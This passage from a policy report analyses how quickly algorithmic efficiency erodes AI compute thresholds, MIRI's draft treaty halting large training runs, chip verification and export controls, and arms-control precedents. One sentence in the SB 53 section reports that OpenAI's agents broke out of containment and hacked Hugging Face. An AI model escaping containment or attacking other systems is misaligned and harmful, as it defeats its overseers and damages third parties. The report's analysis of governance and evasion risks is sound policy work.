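| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 11 months |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP | 1.5 years | 8 months | 5 months |

The time gained by lowering a compute threshold grows only with the logarithm of the reduction. Each tenfold cut, such as from $10^{25}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP, adds the same amount of time, and the regulator also has to deal with every model between the two thresholds.

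The formula measures time from when a developer first reaches the capability, which may be months before anyone outside the company hears of it. It also assumes that $g$ stays constant as the compute requirement falls. But if the most important innovations save less compute in small runs, the requirement would fall more slowly as it approached a low threshold.

Kimi K2.5, by contrast, arrived sooner than the formula predicts. Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about six times the EU threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a follower would need nine months to match GPT-5 while staying below the threshold. Moonshot took less than six. A single pair of models can't establish a rate, since OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed, but the case is a reason not to rely on the slow end of the range.

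The same algebra covers a threshold tied to the largest run. If the threshold rises by a factor $r$ each year, the time becomes

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/T)}{\ln g + \ln r}$$

With Kumar and Manning's factor of ten and $r = 5$, the compute needed for a capability that has just appeared in the largest run can fall below the threshold after about ten months at $g = 3$, seven months at $g = 10$ and five months at $g = 60$.

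To keep covering a given capability, a regulator would instead have to lower the threshold by a factor of $g$ every year. If $g$ is 10, a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP falls to $10^{23}$ after two years. By May 2025 Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and fewer than half of them met its criteria for a notable model. So no choice of $T$ lets a regulator keep covering old capabilities without also covering a very long list of models.

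### Capabilities from outside the training run

The formula counts only a model's own training compute, and developers can replace some of it with inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only $10^{24}$ if it reasons at length or makes many attempts.

Under one common rule of thumb, a developer can halve the training compute and keep the same performance by doubling the inference compute, so cutting training compute a hundredfold would require a hundred times as much inference compute for every answer. That would make a mass-market chatbot too expensive to run, but it might be acceptable to someone who needs only a few very good answers, which would be enough for some of the worst misuses.

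Refining a model after pre-training can also improve it with little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A developer just below a threshold could therefore improve its model substantially and stay below it. Developers can also put a model inside software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. The resulting agent may be much more capable than the model alone, with the same training compute.

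Distillation and reuse make it unclear whose compute to count. A developer who distils a stronger model, or who starts from an open-weight one, benefits from compute that somebody else paid for. The AI Act's recitals don't mention the compute used to train the stronger model in distillation. Leaving it out makes a distilled model look less capable than it is, but counting the original model's compute would push every small fine-tune of a large open model over the threshold, including those by hobbyists who changed almost nothing. Heim and Koessler note that many downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and nobody can keep recalculating its total compute.

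Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers what happens to regulation if methods other than scaling up pre-training become the main source of progress. The "pretraining frontier" is Caputo's term for the most that developers can achieve by scaling up pre-training alone with the resources available. As long as progress came from larger pre-training runs, regulators' job was fairly easy. They could track the scarce chips and power that the runs needed and use scaling laws to roughly forecast the next model, and only a few rich companies could afford the runs. Once other methods matter as much, more companies can compete, and regulators may not know in advance which ones to watch.

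Caputo also points out that the EU's compute threshold probably matters more in practice than the law's wording suggests. Legally, it creates only a presumption, and the Commission can designate models on other grounds. But the EU's AI Office has limited staff and can't evaluate every general-purpose model, so it needs a cutoff to decide where to look, and the compute figure is the only one the law provides.

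The essay dates from early 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs. Caputo took seriously the idea that pre-training was stalling for lack of data, though the essay noted that others disagreed. Spending on compute has kept rising steeply since then. But the argument only requires other methods to produce large gains, whether or not pre-training has stalled, and OpenAI went from GPT-4o to its GPT-5 series on a single base model. Fewer new companies have entered than the essay expected. Moonshot could match GPT-5 with far less compute, but the companies that reach new capabilities first still spend billions of dollars.

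### Diminishing returns to compute

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that an enormous compute budget will eventually stop giving much of an advantage. They start from a scaling law in which a model's loss, or its error in predicting text, falls as a power of compute:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

They then compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Better algorithms (2.8-fold a year) and better chips (1.4-fold) help both equally, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, which brings its growth to 14-fold. If both start with the same compute $C_0$, the gap between their losses after $t$ years is

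$$\Delta L = 1070\left[(3.9^t C_0)^{-0.155} - (14^t C_0)^{-0.155}\right]$$

The gap between the leader and the meek developer widens at first because the leader's loss falls faster. It narrows later, when the leader has little removable loss left and the meek developer is still making progress. With these numbers, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years and is less than half its peak by year ten, even though the leader is then spending more than 300,000 times as much money.

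There are good reasons to doubt that capability simply follows loss. If it did, models on either side of a compute threshold would eventually differ in cost but be able to do much the same things. Small differences in accuracy compound over a task with many steps, so the leader keeps its advantage for longer on the kind of work that AI agents do. The timing also depends on the scaling law, and with an older one the gap peaks only after about ten years. The leading developers now train with reinforcement learning and on synthetic data, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether the model holds under either practice, because it assumes that every AI model is learning to predict the same body of human text.

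Their own data are mixed. The best scores among models sold at a fixed low price moved quickly towards the best scores overall, but for models of a fixed size the gap stayed constant or grew. More recent evidence doesn't look much like convergence either, since open-weight models have stayed a few months behind a frontier that has sped up.

Fixed compute thresholds have a problem even if developers with less compute never catch up with the leaders. They only have to reach the capability that originally worried the regulator, and the leaders may have moved far beyond it by then.

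### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler knew about most of these weaknesses in 2024 but still defended thresholds, because they want regulators to use them mainly to decide which developers must notify the regulator and test their models for dangerous capabilities. The test results, rather than the amount of compute, then determine which safeguards a model needs. Regulators may impose some precautions based on compute alone, as long as they can lift them if the model turns out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler also think that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all.

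If a threshold used this way covers too many models, the problem is tolerable, because the developer of a harmless model above it only has to complete some paperwork and a round of testing. Heim and Koessler would consider raising the threshold if experience showed that the models it covers pose little risk, or if it began to burden companies with few resources. They would consider lowering it as efficiency improves, and they don't claim to know whether the reasons for raising it or lowering it will be stronger.

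The alternatives are also worse than critics tend to admit. Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that without a threshold, regulators would have to order expensive tests for every new model, most of which couldn't possibly be dangerous. Large companies could afford these tests more easily than startups. Regulators could easily count a model's users instead, but only after its release, which is too late if the model helps people build weapons.

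A compute filter works best for capabilities that no model has yet. These have usually appeared first in very large training runs, so testing the largest models gives early warning. GPT-5 is a partial exception because it used less compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch estimates that it was still well above $10^{25}$ FLOP. For such capabilities, the erosion time $t$ is roughly how long a government has, after the first model with a dangerous capability, before somebody could build another that the rule doesn't cover. Seven months to two years is enough time to fix some software and warn some hospitals, but not to rebuild a power grid's defences.

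Other parts of the defence have held up less well. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. At a rate of tenfold a year, progress uses up a tenfold margin in one year, which is fast for a legislature. They also argued that thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a less capable model. As they acknowledge, this assumes a given architecture and training algorithm. The argument fails when a developer distils someone else's model.

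California adopted a compute threshold after some hesitation. Governor Gavin Newsom questioned such thresholds in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that relied on one. SB 53, the narrower law he later signed, still defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the National Law Review. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue test protects startups that cross the compute threshold, but it doesn't extend the law to capable models trained below it.

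Raw compute will be hard to replace in that definition. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department's reviews must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Few measures other than compute do well on all three.

The usefulness of a compute threshold also depends on the rules that apply to the models it selects. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said this didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, a separate test based on the incident rather than on training compute. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, said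 that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

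## How long could an international limit on AI training hold?

A treaty that bans large training runs can withstand much less erosion of its compute threshold than a law that makes developers report and test their largest models, because the treaty fails if a single government or company secretly builds the forbidden system.

The most developed proposal for such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it before learning how to control it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They want the US and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence,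 for decades if necessary, while people keep using existing AI. They concede that the political will doesn't exist yet.

### What the draft treaty would do

The draft bans any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

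A separate cap of $10^{23}$ FLOP covers further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight and can't be recalled under any treaty, but the cap is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

Enforcement depends on finding the chips. Each country would have to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check whether anyone was training a new model. If they couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Factories would have to account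 for each new AI chip until it reached a monitored site.

The draft also restricts research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on methods for spreading one training run across many small sites. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis stays legal. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research", but they don't think the treaty would last without these limits.

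### How efficiency gains would erode the treaty

Consider the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. In a year, 16 of them deliver

$$16 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Suppose some dangerous capability now takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. The small cluster can't train a model with that capability today, but it could once training became 500 times as efficient. That would take about 5.7 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, 2.7 years if it falls tenfold and 1.5 years if it falls 60-fold. The draft uses the threefold figure. Scher's separate estimate of about 20-fold a year would give roughly two years.

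Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat could get more computation out of the same chips by using less precise arithmetic and keeping them busy 50% of the time. The cluster would then deliver about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a year, which would shorten the three waits to 4.8, 2.3 and 1.3 years.

The table repeats the first calculation for other cluster sizes. The last column gives the draft's estimate of when countries will have registered all clusters above that size.

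| H100s in the cluster | Efficiency gain needed | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8-fold | 1.9 years | 11 months | 6 months | Day 10 |
| 100 | 79-fold | 4.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 500-fold | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 7,900-fold | 8.2 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years | Never |

These times are rough estimates. A small cluster's limited memory makes it hard to train a very large model, and its owner has to know the newest methods. But a patient owner could train for longer than a year or start from an open-weight model. The second option is a weakness in the draft. Under its assumptions, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP, so they would reach the $10^{23}$ cap on further training in 73 days without being monitored.

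A treaty could counter this erosion by repeatedly lowering its cap. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the US and China both agree to keep it. Even then, a lower cap only restrains people whose chips are visible to inspectors.

The treaty could also require countries to monitor smaller clusters. If training became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after the second. If it became ten times as efficient, the limit would have to fall below two after the first year. Monitoring would then have to extend to consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. The remaining option is to slow the research that makes training more efficient.

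Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also conclude that enforcement fails first for small clusters. They find that inspectors can control chips in monitored buildings whatever the size of the cluster, since they can always cut the power. Tracking new chips also stays feasible, because so few factories make them. But finding hidden chips does not stay feasible for small clusters, because satellites reliably detect only data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s.

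If the tracking of new chips works, the hidden stock can't grow, and it would shrink as chips fail, typically after only a few years. This would help the treaty only slightly. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, 90% of the hidden chips would have to fail every year to cancel the gain.

### Would a compute cap slow research by itself?

Researchers need compute for their experiments, so a cap might slow efficiency gains without any ban on research. Barnett (2025), who co-wrote the draft treaty, tested this idea on past innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The paper lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated from the original paper the total compute behind its experiments and the capacity of the hardware they ran on.

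About half of the innovations could still have been developed under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half could have been developed with only eight H100s. A quarter took almost no training compute because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, although some of these needed many chips to test. The Transformer took only about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

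The draft treaty would have been even more permissive than these caps. It lets anyone do a training run below $10^{22}$ FLOP without reporting it, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of that size about every 100 seconds. Inspectors in the building might notice these runs, but the training cap wouldn't stop them.

Barnett's figures may understate how much a cap would slow future research. The compute used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none. If that continues, the median will reach about $10^{24}$ FLOP and 1,000 H100s in 2028. The study also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to save it, and they would have more reason to do so under a cap.

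Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite premise, that research depends on compute. They model an AI agent's "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that the agent completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

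Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $E$ is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If $E$ grows at a steady rate, $A$ eventually grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Given that compute and time horizons have both grown exponentially since about 2019, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

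Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. Agents that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

A treaty that held $E$ constant would have a larger effect. The second equation then gives $A \propto t^{1/\beta}$ in the long run, so efficiency would keep improving, but more slowly than exponentially. The 16-chip cluster could therefore take far longer to become dangerous than the table indicates.

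But this result depends heavily on the assumption that only compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model by comparing AI models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, and found that time horizons rose with training compute roughly as predicted. That supports the first equation but not the second, which is the one that matters for a treaty. They also note that their model rules out a runaway in which AI researchers keep improving the software without more chips. The draft treaty limits the size of each training run, not the total compute a company may use for experiments, so it wouldn't hold $E$ constant unless inspectors policed experiments too.

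Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest gains appear only in large training runs helps explain why these two studies point to different conclusions. Barnett counts every innovation equally, including the Transformer, which took little compute to invent but helps most in large runs. If Gundlach and colleagues' exponent holds, a 500-fold cut in compute shrinks the Transformer's advantage over older designs about 11-fold. A similar innovation that cuts the compute needed 100-fold at $10^{26}$ FLOP would cut it only about ninefold on the 16-chip cluster.

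Such innovations also look modest in small experiments, so researchers working under a cap might not recognise them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute, including regulatory limits, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Estimates of how long a limit could hold may understate how far researchers would adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent methods may work best at large scale because developers have been scaling up. Researchers under a cap would look for methods that work well with little compute, and these are the methods that would most help someone with a hidden cluster.

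A cap would probably slow progress somewhat, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Halving the exponential rate would double the times in the table, so the 16-chip cluster would need between 3 and 11 years. That would help a lot, but it is well short of the decades the draft is meant to prepare for.

### Policing research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that a research ban was working. Small experiments are the hardest to detect, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

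Researchers are easier to monitor than experiments. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers do work relevant to frontier AI. Most of them would obey a law banning this research, and investors would leave the field. Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

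If progress slowed in proportion, cutting the number of researchers to 10% would stretch the 2.7 years in the cluster example to 27. The real gain would probably be smaller. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing nine in ten of them should slow progress by less than nine-tenths. A well-funded state programme might also be among those that continued.

AI could make a ban on human researchers much less useful. The leading companies are working to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Anyone can copy an AI that does research, and a small one may run on consumer hardware. People would object less to intensive monitoring of AI than of scientists, but inspectors would then have to check what existing models are working on. The draft treaty tries to avoid such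 checks because they are much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

### How long verification takes to build

The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to register all clusters above 16 H100s, but under the schedule in its appendix, finding the smallest ones takes two years. Countries should be monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 1,000 by day ten. Even this schedule depends on governments having already tracked clusters above 1,000 chips before the treaty began.

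Most AI chips are in large data centres, so inspectors could cover most of the world's capacity quickly, but the remainder is still a large number of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. The lower figure is enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million more to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of small and unknown owners.

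Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. Governments could start whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work fairly soon, although nobody knows how well these would work against a determined state. The other three methods are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Cheats could probably get round all three until engineers improve them substantially.

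Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are the least mature. One example is a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts the chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had such features, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the 16-chip cluster would become dangerous well before the meters were in place.

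Some tools could arrive earlier. Software could confirm a chip's rough location by timing its replies to a few dozen trusted servers, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari reports an estimate that this would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add monitoring to existing chips in one to two years once the secure technology exists, provided governments already know where the chips are. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors inside data centres, which would require many people but no new technology.

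### Export controls as a way to buy time

The US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Governments can restrict these goods without a treaty because a few companies in allied countries control the supply.

Export controls delay a rival by limiting its compute. If they leave a country with a tenth of the compute a capability needs, its developers must wait for a tenfold efficiency gain, which takes between seven months and about two years. Leaving it with a hundredth only doubles the delay. In practice the delay should be shorter, because the country will keep adding chips.

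The controls also keep more chips where a later treaty could monitor them, which may matter more in the long run. Scher and colleagues would be stricter with chipmaking equipment than with chips, because a factory can keep supplying chips to a country for years after that country leaves the treaty.

Several things weaken the controls. Buyers can get chips through third countries, rent them from foreign cloud companies or combine larger numbers of weaker chips. Sellers usually can't verify where their chips end up. China is also developing its own chip industry. Distributed training, which links chips at separate sites, reduces the need for one large cluster. Ansari notes that startups have used it to train models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

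Barnett argues that export controls are also unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because these countries already have enough chips to run the necessary experiments. If so, the controls limit how much compute a rival can devote to a new method, but not its ability to discover one.

Better verification could eventually replace some of the controls. Baker and colleagues point out that if the US could check how buyers used its chips, it could allow more sales without giving up its security aims.

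### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways governments that reject a halt today could lose the ability to impose one later. It also assesses how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip owners can evade monitoring | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new ones | |
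| Training limits | | Distributed training; research restrictions fail | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases an autonomous one |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; weak enforcement | Society depends on AI; geopolitical changes | |

The almost irreversible developments all involve information, which people can copy. Barnett argues that training a catastrophically dangerous model would be one such development, even if the developer never released it. The weights of the largest open models fill about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A government that deleted such a model could not prove to its rivals that no copy was left. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it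 takes only a few, so once the model exists, inspectors would have to monitor very small clusters.

These developments also make one another worse. For instance, untracked chips matter more as training needs less compute, and a model that can do AI research could undermine a ban on humans doing it.

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, given without probabilities. A few are debatable. For example, governments could recover from losing track of existing chips if they controlled new production, since the lost chips would wear out within a few years. The rating for algorithmic progress is much harder to dispute, because nobody can make researchers worldwide forget a published method.

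Most of the steps that *The Closing Window* recommends are much less disruptive than a halt. Governments could start tracking chips now, encourage small buyers to rent from the cloud instead of owning hardware, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated. They could also pay for research on monitoring, and the US and China could tell each other where their large data centres are. Even a government that never wants a treaty would find some use for better information about chips.

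### Feasibility, cost and intrusiveness

The draft's inspection rules fall short of its aims. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which at first consists of the US and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection on its own soil. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, and it need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year, which is few if thousands of small clusters might be hidden there. Under the draft, both countries are expected to rely heavily on their own intelligence services instead. The draft also allows checks to be less intrusive at sensitive military sites, which seem an obvious place for a secret project.

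Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would miss out on useful AI, the US would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Letting people keep using today's models reduces these losses, but only if inspectors can tell permitted use from forbidden training. If they can't, the chips have to be switched off, and people lose the benefits of existing AI too.

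Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and they recommend verifying only projects that use thousands of chips. That recommendation is incompatible with a treaty that has to cover clusters of 16 chips.

Enforcing the research ban could be even more intrusive. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including software that monitors employees, search warrants, sting operations and polygraphs, but accepts that scientists haven't shown polygraphs to be reliable. Researchers could go to prison for work that is legal and well paid today.

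Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research, and that an unrestrained race to superintelligence could leave a handful of people with far more power than any inspector would have. This is a strong answer for someone who thinks superintelligence is close, but someone who expects it to take many decades, or never to arrive, would get little in return for accepting the surveillance.

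As a last resort, the draft would allow members to sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that never joined, if they had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. This might deter a government from building a large secret facility, though it could also start a war. It would do less to deter someone with 16 H100s, which fit into two servers in an ordinary building.

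## What does the history of arms control show about when to act?

Governments have banned some weapons before any army used them, and others only after a long war had shown what they could do. Some early bans failed and some late ones worked, so the record doesn't support a simple rule that earlier is better. It does show what gets harder and what gets easier as a weapon matures.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts since antiquity to restrict weapons. Most of the cases in the table come from it.

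| Weapon | Stage it had reached | What governments agreed | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped from balloons | Barely developed | 1899 ban for five years, renewed in 1907 | No |
| Battleships | In service for decades | 1922 limits on tonnage | For 14 years |
| Poison gas | Used on a huge scale in the First World War | 1925 ban on use, 1993 ban on possession | Mostly |
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads | Deployed by the US, in development in the Soviet Union | 1972 agreement left them unlimited | There was no limit |
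| Intermediate-range missiles | Deployed by both sides | 1987 ban | Until 2019 |
| Blinding lasers | About to go on sale | 1995 ban on use and transfer | So far |

### Multiple warheads and the point of no return

A MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) lets one missile send several nuclear warheads to different targets. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a missile in its silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one, but if each carries ten, a single missile can destroy five. This gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis.

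The US began deploying multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) before arms talks produced an agreement. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, recounts that President Johnson approved the MIRV programme in January 1965 and proposed arms talks to Moscow two years later. The US first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. The two countries signed their first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, in May 1972. It capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

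A ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles would have been much easier to verify than a ban on deploying them. Each country could watch the other's test flights with satellites and radar, but a missile in its silo looks the same from outside whether it carries one warhead or ten. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, quotes Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, as saying that an inspector would have had to get inside the nose cone, or at least X-ray it at close range, before the owner had time to swap the warheads. Scoville doubted that either government would allow this. A test ban would also have discouraged deployment, because no military wants to rely on a missile it has never flown.

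The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) describes a "point of no return" at which one side had tested its multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) enough to trust them, and the other would have to assume that deployment had begun and respond. In October 1969 the committee's investigators found no firm evidence that either the United States or the Soviet Union had reached that point, but the American tests were due to end in June 1970.

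Shortly before the first MIRV test, the US Department of Defense memo *MIRV Testing* recommended postponing full flight tests until the end of 1968 to keep the option of a ban open. The delay would have cost the Air Force $5 million to $10 million, and the missiles could still have entered service on schedule. The Pentagon's research office objected that the US would negotiate from a stronger position after testing. Others in the Pentagon doubted that anyone could verify even a test ban. The tests went ahead in August 1968.

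Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, opposed a moratorium in 1969. In December 1974 he told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, is sceptical of this regret. His *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) points out that Kissinger had warned President Nixon in July 1970 that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union followed. His *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) argues that the US could have monitored a test ban, but that hard-liners in both capitals did not want to be constrained.

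If Krepon is right, better foresight alone wouldn't have produced a ban. Kissinger also gave a partly political explanation in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, writing that MIRVs were the only funded strategic offensive programme the US had to counter a rapid Soviet build-up. But he also admitted that he had wrongly doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future.

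Governments' willingness to negotiate also depended on who was ahead. The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964 because it was behind, and Kieninger writes that its leaders wanted to reach parity before negotiating. By 1970 the US had MIRVs ready and didn't much want to give them up. According to the Soviet ambassador's memoirs, Kissinger joked that Moscow was very smart to suggest banning something that only the Americans had.

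### Bans agreed before use

Governments agreed at the Hague in 1899 not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* reproduces the text, which applied only to wars between signatories. They feared that aircraft would fly over the front lines and bomb undefended cities, though nobody yet knew what aircraft could do. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. In 1907 governments renewed the expired ban and added a rule against bombarding undefended towns by any means.

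A month after the First World War began, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing cities. Scharre and Lamberth note that the delegates hadn't foreseen how futile it would be to defend against air attack. A rule that protected only undefended towns therefore didn't help much.

The same conference banned projectiles that spread poison gas and bullets that expand in the body. Governments adopted all three bans together, so timing can't explain why only the one on bullets kept its weapon off the battlefield. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters and argued that the gas ban covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an early ban is more likely to work if it prohibits an intended effect, because drafters are bad at predicting technical details.

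The 1995 ban on blinding lasers follows that advice. It covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) reports that nobody suggested describing the weapons' technical characteristics. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban.

The hard part of banning blinding laser weapons was getting governments interested. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. When it tried again with Switzerland in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Then, in spring 1995, a Chinese company advertised a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was also about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre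 away, although its stated purpose was to disable optical equipment. Doswald-Beck credits these products with ending much of the indifference. The US dropped its opposition on 1 September, governments adopted the ban on 13 October, and the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser.

By then the danger looked real, but no army yet depended on the weapon. Armies also gave up little by accepting the ban, since they could keep using lasers to aim, measure distance and dazzle people temporarily. Ten countries wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification, and the negotiators left production out of the ban. The case is encouraging for weapons of modest value, but it is weak evidence about a technology that governments think could win a war.

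### Limits that move the competition elsewhere

Britain, the US, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to avoid an expensive arms race. It set the tonnage of their largest warships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The treaty had no inspectors, perhaps because governments assumed they could see each other building battleships. Most signatories scrapped many battleships, according to the US Navy.

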